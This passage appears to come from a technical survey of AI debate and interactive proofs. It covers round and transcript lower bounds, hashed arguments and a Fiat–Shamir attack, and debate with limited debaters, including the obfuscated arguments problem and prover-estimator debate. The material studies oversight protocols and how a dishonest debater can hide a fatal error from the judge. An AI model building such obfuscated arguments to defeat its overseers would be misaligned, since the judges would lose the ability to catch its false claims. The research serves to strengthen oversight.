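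The judge makes two queries per run and can only read *a*₁, *x*₁ and *b*₃, so it never reads round 2. Suppose that when *x*₁ is 1, Bob writes *b*₃ = 1 if Alice opened with 1, and otherwise copies *a*₂. If round 2 is deleted, he assumes that *a*₂ was 0. When Alice opens with 0, he then writes *b*₃ = 0, which doesn't affect the verdict because the judge reads *x*₁ instead of *b*₃. When she opens with 1, he writes 1 as before.

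The judge also doesn't read two of the remaining bits, *b*₁ and *a*₃. The same argument works for single moves, so the designer can delete these bits too.

| Version | Moves in order | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂, *b*₂, *a*₃, *b*₃ | 3 |
| Without round 2 | *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₃, *b*₃ | 2 |
| Without the other unread bits | *a*₁, *b*₃ | 1 |

The lemma deletes whole rounds because, in other debates, deleting single bits can leave one debater with several moves in a row. That debater can send them as one message, but in the strict one-bit model, the other debater must write filler between them.

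(A judge who simply read *x*₁ would need one query and no debate. The lemma shortens the transcript for a given judge but doesn't look for a better judge.)

### Dropping a quantifier

The lemma is easier to see in terms of quantifiers. Bob can force a win in the three-round debate exactly when

for every *a*₁ there is a *b*₁ such that for every *a*₂ there is a *b*₂ such that for every *a*₃ there is a *b*₃ such that (*a*₁ = 0 and *x*₁ = 1) or (*a*₁ = 1 and *b*₃ = 1).

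The condition at the end mentions only *a*₁ and *b*₃, apart from the input. "For every *a*₂" means that the rest of the statement must hold for both *a*₂ = 0 and *a*₂ = 1. Since the rest doesn't mention *a*₂, these are the same requirement, and the quantifier can go. "There is a *b*₂" can go for the same reason. What remains is

for every *a*₁ there is a *b*₃ such that (*a*₁ = 0 and *x*₁ = 1) or (*a*₁ = 1 and *b*₃ = 1).

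The invented moves correspond to a standard idea in logic. *Strong (D)QBF Dependency Schemes via Pure Paths with Applications to Proof Checking* (Chew and Peitl, 2026) describes a winning strategy for the "there is" player as a set of Skolem functions, each of which calculates the value of one of that player's variables from the opponent's earlier moves. Bob's third move, for instance, is a function *F*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃). When round 2 is deleted, he uses *F*(*a*₁, 0, *a*₃). He uses the same 0 in all his later functions, so his moves stay consistent.

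Chew and Peitl call a dependency spurious if the order of the variables allows one variable to depend on another, but forbidding this doesn't change whether the formula is true. Every dependency on an unread bit is spurious, and a dependency on a bit that the judge reads can be too. In the example, Bob sees *a*₁ before he writes *b*₃, but he doesn't need to, because writing 1 is always at least as good as writing 0.

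### Deletion and reordering

Deletion keeps the remaining moves in their original order. Reordering them is unsafe in general because it changes what the debaters know when they move. For example, a debater can copy the other's bit only by going second.

Swaps that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Suppose Alice writes *a*, Bob writes *b* and *c*, and Bob wins if *c* is 1 exactly when *a* and *b* differ.

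| Order | Who can force a win |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | Bob |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | Bob |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | Bob |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | Alice |

Bob can make either of his moves before Alice's, because he can use the other to adjust to hers. If he makes both first, Alice picks the value of *a* that makes him lose. The judge reads all three bits in every run, so applying the lemma would not delete any of them.

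Two neighbouring variables can safely swap places if neither depends on the other, but Slivovsky and Szeider (2012), in *Computing Resolution-Path Dependencies in Linear Time*, point out that a series of swaps needs stronger conditions. Computing the dependencies exactly is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as deciding who wins. Solvers for quantified formulas therefore use faster methods that may keep some false dependencies but never discard a real one.

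When the judge makes few queries, unread bits are much easier to find, because the look-up table from the proof about PSPACE/poly is short and any position missing from it is unread.

### How close the bound is to the real length

The bound on the number of rounds that survive deletion is exact. Suppose a judge reads *a*₁, then *b*₂ if *a*₁ was 0 or *b*₃ if it was 1, and outputs the second bit it reads. The judge makes two queries and might read a bit from any of the three rounds, so 2² − 1 = 3 rounds remain. But Bob can always win by writing ones, so this debate only decides a function that always equals 1, which needs no transcript.

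The protocols from the previous section are more useful for comparison. With *q* queries, cross-examination can handle a circuit of 2^(*q*−3) gates. Excluding filler, its transcript has one bit per gate plus a pointer of *q* − 3 bits, while the walk down a circuit needs only *q* − 1 bits.

| Queries | Limit on reachable places | Cross-examination transcript | Circuit-walk transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
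| 13 | 8,191 | 1,034 bits | 12 bits |
| 23 | about 8.4 million | about 1 million bits | 22 bits |
| 43 | about 8.8 trillion | about 1.1 trillion bits | 42 bits |

Cross-examination is within a factor of about eight of the limit. The limit allows the location of every query to depend on all the earlier answers, but some of the judge's queries in cross-examination depend on less. Bob's pointer is in the same place in every run, and the locations of the judge's last three queries depend on the pointer but not on each other's answers.

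The walk branches only in which input it reads. For the AND/OR tree with 1,024 inputs, the first ten queries always go to the same ten transcript bits, and the eleventh can go to any of the 1,024 inputs. If a function depends on all *n* of its inputs, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which leaves at most 2^*q* − 1 − *n* reachable places for the transcript. With 11 queries and 1,024 inputs, that is 1,023 places, and the walk uses ten of them.

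The limit is also lower for some kinds of judge. Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, studies how many variables can affect a function that takes *q* queries to evaluate. If the function is monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes its value from 1 to 0, the number is at most 2^*q*/4 + 2. If a judge has a monotone rule and makes 13 queries, at most 2,050 bits can affect the verdict, rather than 8,191. If a judge always reads the same *q* places, at most *q* rounds remain after the unread ones are deleted.

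### When the lemma doesn't help

The lemma doesn't help if the judge reads everything. In the formulas that Irving and colleagues use to compare training methods, the human's verdict takes the question and every statement as input, so there are no unread rounds to delete. The numerical bound doesn't help either, because if the judge reads all 20 bits of a ten-round debate, it only guarantees that a million rounds are enough.

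The bound also grows too fast to be useful unless *q* is logarithmic. For a million-bit input, it is about 10¹² rounds with 2 log *n* queries (about 40), and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with √*n* queries (1,000). A human judge who reads a single 40-character sentence reads 320 bits, at eight bits per character, which gives a bound of about 10⁹⁶ rounds.

For such judges, it is better to count the bits the judge might read directly. Suppose Bob's ten-bit pointer selects one of 1,024 sentences by Alice, each 320 bits long, and the judge reads only the pointer and that sentence. Depending on the pointer, the judge might read any of 10 + 1,024 × 320 = 327,690 bits. All other bits can be deleted, and the same proof works when the honest debater has to invent a whole message instead of a single bit.

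Coin flips weaken the bound because each outcome may lead the judge to read different places in the transcript. With *r* coins, the judge can reach at most 2^*r* · (2^*q* − 1) places, and the rest can still be deleted without affecting the probability of either verdict. The number of reachable places is polynomial for a constant number of queries and on the order of log *n* coins. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues put no limit on the coins of their randomised judge, so the judge might be able to reach every bit of a transcript of any length. Newman's theorem limits the number of reading plans, but there are still more plans than bits in the transcript, so the plans can cover all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for converting a randomised judge into a deterministic one therefore still depends on the number of rounds.

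The proof relies on a strategy that wins after every possible history, so it doesn't matter which move the honest debater invents. A language model trained to debate isn't guaranteed to have such a strategy. If its training debates never included an opponent who wrote a string of zeros, it may respond unpredictably when told that one did. This is an inference from how the proof works, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim it.

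Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's performance depends on the recorded history. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of language models with and without their own earlier replies in the conversation. GPT-4o-mini's final success rate was 89.6% without those replies and 68.8% with them. Mistral-7B's rates were 35.4% and 6.3%. Llama-4 Scout also did better without them, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. These are small or older models, and the tasks were not debates. Removing real replies, which helped here, also differs from inventing an opponent's move.

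The effect may be hard to predict for a given model. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), performance dropped when a task was spread over several turns, and the size of the drop varied with both the task and the model. Models that did better when given the whole task at once were not necessarily more robust to spreading it out.

Training the debaters on the shortened debate from the start would avoid the problem, because they would never need to imagine the deleted rounds. The lemma guarantees that a winning strategy exists in the shorter debate, but not that training will find it.

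## Proofs that rounds or transcripts cannot be cut further

Nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE needs more than a constant number of rounds with a polynomial-time verifier. Such a proof would also show that P and PSPACE differ, which is still open, because the verifier can solve any problem in P without a prover. Most limits on rounds are therefore conditional on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The main exception is for verifiers that read only part of the input.

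### Constant rounds and coNP

A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have a short certificate. The standard example is deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment, where any satisfying assignment certifies a "no" answer. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that if every problem in coNP had an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

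To see why, take a second-level question: is there an *x* such that for every *y* some efficient check succeeds? The prover sends *x*. What remains is a coNP claim about an input that includes *x*, and by assumption the prover can prove it in a constant number of turns. Babai and Moran's method merges the whole conversation into two messages, coins from the verifier and an answer from the prover. With public coins, the verifier need never reject a true claim, so the answer to the original question is "yes" exactly when

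for every sequence of coins there is an answer that the verifier accepts.

This question begins with "for every" instead of the original's "there is". If every second-level question allows this swap, the quantifiers in higher-level questions can also be swapped and merged, so all the higher levels equal the second.

The theorem also implies that graph isomorphism is probably not NP-complete. Graph non-isomorphism has a two-message interactive proof. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every coNP problem would reduce to graph non-isomorphism and so have a two-message proof too, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

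### Between constant and polynomial

This theorem doesn't rule out proofs with, for example, log *n* rounds for every problem in PSPACE. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) addresses the intermediate cases with a different conjecture. Sum-check can prove that a formula of length *n* with *v* variables has at most *k* satisfying assignments using on the order of *v*/log *n* messages, because it can remove about log *n* variables per round.

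Suppose a proof had *m* messages, where *m* grows more slowly than *v*/log *n*. Merging them into two would give a proof of length *n*^*O*(*m*) = 2^*O*(*m* log *n*) = 2^*o*(*v*), where *o*(*v*) grows more slowly than *v*. The conjecture is that no two-message proof for counting solutions is that short. If it holds, then for every well-behaved growing function *m*(*n*) up to *n*/log *n*, some problem has a proof with *m*(*n*) messages but none whose number of messages grows more slowly. For example, log² *n* messages would be enough for formulas with log³ *n* variables, but log^1.9 *n* would not. Babai and Moran's method reduces the number of messages by any constant factor, and under this conjecture no general method can do better.

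### Searching all short transcripts

Limits on transcript length are simpler to explain. If the transcript is short, the verifier can go through every possible conversation itself and doesn't need the prover. Goldreich and Håstad (1997) turned this idea into algorithms in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*. Their theorems are unconditional. A conjecture is needed only to judge whether such an algorithm is plausible for a given problem.

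| What is at most *c* bits | Coins | Algorithm that decides the problem | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| all messages, and the verifier's coins | public or private | deterministic | 2^*O*(*c*) · poly(*n*) |
| all messages | public or private | randomised | 2^*O*(*c*) · poly(*n*) |
| the prover's messages | public | randomised | 2^*O*(*c* log *c*) · poly(*n*) |
| the prover's messages | private | randomised, with an oracle for NP | 2^*O*(*c* log *c*) · poly(*n*) |

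In the first row, the algorithm builds the full tree of conversations and coin sequences and works back from the leaves. At the prover's turns it takes the largest acceptance probability among the possible messages, and at the verifier's turns it takes the average. The value at the root is the highest acceptance probability any prover can achieve, which is at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones.

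If there is no limit on the coins, the tree has too many endings to check, so the algorithm samples them. Suppose the whole conversation takes at most 10 bits. A prover's strategy assigns a message to each partial conversation, so there are at most 2^10,240 strategies. With 360,000 random coin sequences, the probability that a particular strategy's success rate on the sample differs from its true rate by more than 0.1 is so small that its sum over all strategies is still negligible. The algorithm can therefore find the strategy that does best on the sample, and that strategy's true success rate will almost certainly be within 0.1 of its rate on the sample.

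If only the prover's messages are short, the verifier's messages can have exponentially many values, so the algorithm also samples at each of the verifier's turns. This is easy with public coins, since the verifier's messages are random strings. With private coins, the next message must come from coins that fit the conversation so far. Finding such coins may be hard, so the algorithm gets them from the oracle in the last row.

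A satisfiability proof for formulas with *n* variables that exchanged only √*n* bits in total would give an algorithm that runs in time 2^*O*(√*n*), times a factor polynomial in the formula's length. This is far faster than any known algorithm. The exponent is linear in the number of bits exchanged, and Goldreich and Håstad see little room to improve it by more than a constant factor. A prover for an NP problem can always send the certificate, so a substantially better exponent would give every NP problem an algorithm that runs in time subexponential in the certificate's length.

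The same search works for debates. A judge that uses no randomness can go through all 2^*c* transcripts of a *c*-bit debate and work out which debater can force a win. If *c* is on the order of log *n*, this takes polynomial time, so the debate decides only problems in P. Unless P equals PSPACE, the debaters must therefore write more than that for the hardest problems in PSPACE, even though the judge may need to read only about log *n* bits.

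### Provers who say little

A verifier can also guess the prover's answers. If the prover sends *b* bits in total, a random guess agrees with the best prover with probability 2^(−*b*), so a true claim passes at least about that often. If false claims passed noticeably less often, the verifier could estimate the pass rate by repeated guessing and decide the question alone. For ten bits, this takes thousands of runs. So a protocol in which the prover sends ten bits can't have an error much below one in a thousand unless the problem is easy. The graph protocol with twenty copies is at this limit, because the prover sends 20 bits and the error is 2⁻²⁰.

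With an ordinary constant error, even one bit from the prover can be useful. For example, the graph protocol with a single copy handles a problem that has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Goldreich and Håstad asked for evidence that not every problem in NP has a proof system in which the prover sends so few bits. Their own theorem doesn't provide it, because an algorithm with an NP oracle solves every NP problem immediately.

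Goldreich and colleagues gave evidence that the prover's messages cannot always be shortened. They showed that if a problem has an interactive proof in which the prover sends little, then its "no" answers can be proved as well.

The argument is simplest when the honest prover always succeeds on true claims. It uses a game in which the verifier, instead of flipping coins, chooses its messages to try to reach a rejection. The messages must be consistent, meaning that some sequence of coin flips would have produced all of them. The prover has a winning strategy if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the verifier has one, because one player must, and a prover with a winning strategy could make the honest verifier always accept.

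That strategy is a table with one verifier message for each sequence of bits the prover might have sent so far. With ten bits the table has at most 2,047 entries, and with *b* bits it takes 2^*b* · poly(*n*) bits to write down. Anyone can check it by trying all the prover's answers, so it is a written refutation of the false claim. If *b* is on the order of log *n*, the table has polynomial length. If an NP-complete problem had such a proof, then NP would equal coNP, and every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of unsatisfiability.

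If the honest prover sometimes fails, one rejection no longer refutes a claim, so the parties have to count the coin sequences that make the original verifier reject. These make up at least two-thirds of all sequences if the claim is false and at most one-third if it is true. A new prover shows that this number is large, using hashing as in Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion. The parties have to follow every message the original prover might send, which adds a factor of 2^*b*.

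Goldwasser and Sipser make up for lost accuracy by repeating the protocol, but that would defeat the purpose here because the prover would have to send more. Goldreich and colleagues instead sort the verifier's possible messages into finer groups and have the new verifier sample several of them, which keeps the accumulated loss below a factor of two. If the original proof has *m* messages, the proof of the opposite claim has *O*(*m*) messages and complexity 2^*b* · poly(*m*^*m*, *n*).

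If every NP problem had a constant-round proof in which the prover sends on the order of log *n* bits, every coNP problem would have a constant-round proof, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. If the prover may send a power of log *n* bits, in any number of rounds, the hierarchy would collapse in a weaker sense, with checks that take quasi-polynomial time (2 to a power of log *n*). A prover for an NP-complete problem therefore probably can't send as few bits as in these two cases, but the results leave open whether it could send half as many bits as the certificate contains.

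Goldreich and colleagues study interactive proofs in which the prover sends only one bit. Let *c* be the minimum probability of accepting a true claim with an honest prover, and *s* the maximum probability of accepting a false one. For constants with 1 > *c*² > *s* > *c*/2, these proofs decide exactly the problems in SZK, the class of problems with statistical zero-knowledge proofs, from which the verifier learns almost nothing except that the claim is true. The condition *s* > *c*/2 reflects the guessing argument, because a random guess of one bit is right half the time. The condition *c*² > *s* comes from a limitation of earlier work on SZK, and whether it is needed was left open.

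### Checkable debates can't always be short

The length of Drucker's spot-checkable debates is close to the size of the judge's circuit, even if the original debate was short. He doubts that their length can always be made polynomial in the original debate's length, because of a result by Fortnow and Santhanam about written proofs.

A formula with 100 variables may have billions of clauses. A satisfying assignment is only 100 bits long, but checking it means reading all the clauses. Fortnow and Santhanam showed that satisfiable formulas with *q* variables cannot all have spot-checkable proofs of length polynomial in *q* alone unless NP is contained in coNP/poly, which would mean that unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates for a verifier with advice.

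Such a proof format would let us shrink the formula to a list of polynomially many (in *q*) of the verifier's spot checks, drawn at random. If the formula has no solution, every candidate proof fails a constant fraction of all possible checks, and there are few enough candidates that, with high probability, each one fails at least one check on the list. The list is then a small problem with the same answer as the huge formula.

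Holenstein and Künzler (2018), in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, note that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level if NP were contained in coNP/poly. The limit on written proofs is therefore conditional. For debates, Drucker argues by analogy and doesn't give a theorem.

### More rounds help when the verifier reads little

Limits can be proved unconditionally for interactive proofs of proximity because their verifiers read only part of the input, and no amount of computation can reveal the bits a verifier hasn't read. Gur and Rothblum (2017) prove in *A Hierarchy Theorem for Interactive Proofs of Proximity* that additional rounds make such proofs more powerful.

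There is a single property that, for every constant *r*, has a proof with *O*(*r*²) rounds and verification time *t* = *n*^*O*(1/*r*), but the verifier in any *r*-round proof of it needs time at least *t*¹⁰⁰. The property also has a proof in which the number of rounds and the verification time are both powers of log *n*.

The link between the number of rounds and how much the verifier reads comes from circuit complexity. A suitable task is deciding, from an error-correcting encoding of a message, whether the message's number of 1s is divisible by three. Encodings of different messages differ in many places, so an encoding of a message whose count is not divisible by three is far from every correct input, and the verifier must reject it.

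Suppose a proof for this task has *r* rounds and the verifier reads little. A circuit can simulate it with a few layers of gates for each choice by the prover and each coin flip by the verifier, so the circuit's depth depends only on *r*. Each bit of a suitable encoding is the parity of some of the message bits, so the circuit needs parity gates as well as AND and OR gates. Razborov and Smolensky showed in 1987 that shallow circuits of this kind must be very large to count modulo three. The required size grows as the depth shrinks, so a proof with fewer rounds must involve more reading or communication.

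With more rounds, the prover can break the count into a tree with *r* levels, where each node adds up about *n*^(1/*r*) smaller counts. Proving each level by sum-check takes about *r* rounds, so the whole proof takes on the order of *r*² rounds.

The exponent of 100 shows that the gap is larger than a modest polynomial, but only for extremely large inputs. A verifier could read the whole input, so *t*¹⁰⁰ can't be much larger than *n*. With a trillion-bit input, even *t* = 2 would be too large. The theorem describes how the costs grow and isn't a prediction of how many rounds a practical system needs.

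Gur and Rothblum also conclude that, for ordinary interactive proofs, Babai and Moran's way of reducing rounds is almost optimal among black-box methods, which run the original verifier without analysing its program. The hierarchy theorem implies that no classical conversion can match the small overhead of Wood's three-round conversion for quantum proofs of proximity.

Additional rounds can help only up to a point. Wood cites a result by Kalai and Rothblum about verifiers that make *q* queries to an input of length *n* and exchange *c* bits with the prover. For some properties that log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can decide, *q* · *c* must grow at least as fast as *n*. Ignoring constants, a verifier for such a property that reads 1,000 bits of a million-bit input must exchange at least about 1,000 bits with the prover. The result assumes the existence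 of strong pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one.

Wood proves an unconditional limit for properties chosen at random. For example, if 2^(*n*/2) of the 2^*n* possible inputs are chosen at random to count as correct, then for almost every such choice, the number of queries and the communication must add up to at least a constant fraction of *n*. This holds even with quantum messages, unlimited computing time and any number of rounds, so the proof saves at most a constant factor over reading the whole input. Properties that people want to check usually have much more structure than random ones.

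### Hashed proofs against efficient cheaters

All these limits on shortening transcripts assume soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. Protocols that are sound only against efficient provers, called arguments, can have much shorter transcripts.

Kilian showed in 1992 that every problem in NP has an argument in which the communication in both directions and the number of coins are powers of log *n*. His result assumes hash functions for which even circuits of subexponential size can't find two inputs with the same hash. Goldreich and Håstad point out that if ordinary interactive proofs for NP met the same limits on messages and coins, every NP problem could be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

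Kilian's protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it.
2. The prover writes a spot-checkable proof, hashes it in small pieces, hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. It sends this last hash.
3. The verifier sends random coins that determine which bits of the proof it wants to see.
4. The prover sends those bits, with the hashes needed to connect each one to the last hash.

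Suppose the proof has 2³⁰ bits, or about 134 megabytes, and each hash has 256 bits. Connecting one bit to the last hash takes 30 hashes, or 7,680 bits. If a spot check reads three bits and catches a false proof half the time, 100 checks reduce the chance of missing a false proof to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. These checks read 300 bits, and connecting them all to the last hash takes about 290 kilobytes.

The last hash is much shorter than the proof, so many different proofs have the same hash. A prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and then show whichever bits the verifier asked for. Searching all short transcripts therefore no longer decides the problem, because the search would find accepting transcripts for false claims, which an efficient prover can't find.

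Fiat and Shamir proposed a way to remove the remaining interaction from public-coin protocols. The prover computes the verifier's coins itself by hashing the transcript so far. It can then send the whole transcript as one message, and the verifier recomputes the hashes to check the coins.

This replacement changes the guarantee again, because the prover can now try many openings in private. In a live protocol the prover gets one attempt, so a false claim with a one-in-a-million chance of passing will almost certainly fail. A prover who computes the coins alone can try a million openings and send one that works, so the error has to be far smaller.

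The loss can be much worse when a protocol has many rounds. Suppose the parties run ten checks in a row, and a cheater passes each one with probability 1/1,000. In a live conversation, the cheater passes all ten with probability 10⁻³⁰. With hashed coins, the cheater can retry the first check until it passes, which takes about 1,000 attempts, then keep that part of the transcript and work on the second. Passing all ten takes about 10,000 attempts. Running the checks in parallel avoids this attack, because a single hash then determines all the coins.

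Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, which returns an independent random value for every new input. Real hash functions are short programs that anyone can run or build into another program. Researchers had long known of protocols that become unsound with any real hash function, but these were designed to fail.

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found such a failure in a standard argument system based on Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for delegated computation. For any hash function, they could construct a program and a proof of a false claim about its output that the verifier would accept. Roughly, the program computes the hash itself, so it can take the verifier's supposedly unpredictable coins into account. They could also rewrite any program to have this weakness while still computing the same function. The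 attack needs a specially written program, so the danger is greatest when the person who wants to prove a false result also supplies the program.

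## Debaters with limited computing power

Most of the results so far assume that the honest debater can compute anything. This matters most for the debater who disputes a claim. In bisection, for example, even if Bob knows that the computation contains a mistake, he still has to say which half it is in. If he picks the wrong half, the judge finds nothing wrong at the end and the false claim stands.

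A debate with few rounds and a short transcript can therefore still fail if the honest debater can't do the computation needed to win. In what follows, Alice makes a claim and Bob disputes it.

### Recursive debate and obfuscated arguments

In a recursive debate, Alice supports her claim with *q* sub-claims. Bob picks one that he thinks is false, Alice supports it with *q* further sub-claims, and so on for *d* levels. The claims at the bottom are simple enough for a person to judge directly. With *q* = 10 and *d* = 6, the full tree has a million claims at the bottom, but Alice writes only 60 sub-claims and the judge checks one. Bisection works this way with *q* = 2, and it can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

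*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a code review. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value, and the programmer traces through it to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the system in use runs a different version. The judge only has to check the version and never reads the rest of the code.

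Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with human judges and debaters in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

For example, the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows whether a number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor a large number. Suppose *x* is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one sub-claim is false. Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it into ten again, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tries as a divisor. The debate is short even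 if *x* has 2,048 bits, taking about 310 rounds and 3,100 sub-claims.

Bob can run the test to confirm that *x* isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten sub-claims is false. To tell which one, he would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right at each level and almost no chance of reaching the factor. Alice may not know where her error is either.

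Bob has a short proof that Alice is wrong, because anyone can repeat the primality test. But the rules only let him choose one of her intervals, so her choice of sub-claims has made an easy question hard.

If Bob could win by insisting that an error exists somewhere, he could also defeat a correct argument by lying. Most claims have no equivalent of the primality test, so the judge would see a long argument and an opponent who can't point to a mistake, whether or not there is one.

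If Bob picks at random at every level, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/*q*^*d*. But he would need about *q*^*d* debates to catch Alice once, as many as there are claims at the bottom of the tree.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024) avoids the problem by making Alice's argument fully checkable. As in doubly efficient proofs, the honest party and the judge must be efficient, while the dishonest party may have unlimited computing power.

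The argument must be a computation with *T* steps. Some steps are mechanical, and others query the oracle for a human judgment. Bob runs the same computation and compares it with Alice's. The model assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, so Bob can check every step and find any error Alice makes.

The theorems give the following resource requirements, leaving out constant factors. *S* is the number of bits of memory, *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in human judgments.

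| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Oracle queries by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Cross-examination with variable judgments | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

In the bisection protocol, Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round. The stretches have lengths *T*, *T*/2, *T*/4 and so on, so he runs fewer than 2*T* steps in total. Cross-examination uses fewer rounds because Alice writes out all *T* steps.

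These bounds also apply when Alice has to come up with a solution herself, for example a research plan and a justification for each part. In that case, the theorems assume the honest debater already has the solution, so the bounds don't include the work of finding it.

The last row of the table covers judgments that vary from person to person. As with random steps in bisection, a disagreement does not prove that someone lied. Alice therefore states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. To draw the bit, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the bit is 1 if the result is at most Alice's probability. The result is random if either debater chose at random, so neither can control it alone. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability, and the judge then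 puts the question to many people.

Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges this, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem assumes that if every probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* · ε. A computation of the average opinion in a population isn't very sensitive to such changes, but one that checks whether an odd number of people answer "yes" is extremely sensitive, because one changed answer reverses the result. The judge needs on the order of *K*² answers, so the protocol saves human work only if *K* is well below √*T*.

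The constants are large too. With *K* = 1, the paper's sampling rule requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A machine-checked version of the theorem has different constants. A practical protocol could presumably use far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't show this.

The main limitation is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer through a short computation that people can't judge, while a version they can judge is too long for the system to produce. For example, if the system's computation takes a million steps and the human-readable version grows with the square of that number, Alice would have to write a trillion steps. In the code review, she would have to document every part of the program thoroughly enough to answer any reasonable objection in advance. Recursive debate would avoid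 this work but bring back the problem of hidden errors.

### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate returns to recursion, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the error. Alice, the prover, then decides where the debate continues.

Each level starts with a claim and the probability that Bob, the estimator, has already given it.

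1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into *q* sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. A trusted random draw selects one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule determines whether the original claim would be true in that case.
4. The payoff is the difference between this result, counted as 1 or 0, and Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains it if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
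5. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next level, where Bob's probability for it is at stake.

The payoffs test whether Bob is consistent. If his new probabilities imply his old one, the expected payoff is zero. At the bottom level, a human judgment replaces the random draw, so Bob loses at the end if he has been consistent but wrong. The stakes grow by a factor of *r* from one level to the next so that an honest Alice's later gains can make up for her earlier losses. Before the first level, she also gets a small payoff, 1/*r*^(*d*+1), if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

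The factoring example shows how this helps Bob. Suppose the debate has three levels, after which the judge can settle the remaining claim. Bob knows that *x* isn't prime, so he gives Alice's claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely, so each claim of "no factor here" gets 90%. When Alice picks an interval, Bob spreads its 10% chance of containing the factor evenly over its ten parts, so each sub-claim gets 99%. At the next level, each gets 99.9%.

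If Alice can't tell where the factor is, she reaches a part without a factor 999 times out of 1,000. If she says that Bob's probability was too low, she gains 0.001 in each of those cases and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so on average she gains nothing. She could gain on average only by predicting the factor's location better than Bob does.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same estimates to defeat a correct argument. Suppose *x* is prime, Alice says so and uses the same intervals, and Bob gives the same probabilities. Alice gains 0.001 at the bottom level and, on average, nothing at the levels above. With *r* = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/4⁴, or about 0.004, so she falls short.

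Honest arguments therefore have to be stable. An argument is *r*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *r* · ε, however the errors are related. (The papers write ρ for *r*.) With ten intervals, if exactly one answer is wrong in every case, each answer can be wrong only 10% of the time while the conclusion is always wrong. The argument about intervals is no better than 10-stable. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence is usually more stable.

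The first version of this work, a 2025 preprint, had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability. That definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given other answers. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim instead. Chen, Li and Xun, who did not write the preprint, found and corrected the error.

According to the corrected theorem, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/*r*^(*d*+1) against any Bob, provided she can answer every sub-claim that may come up. If Alice is dishonest, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most 1/*r*^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η. This second bound doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice win, though it may make an honest one lose.

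Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob exists by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations and correcting them. Whenever a test based on Alice's abilities can distinguish Bob's estimates from the true answers, they adjust the estimates in the direction the test indicates. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a reasonably small Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

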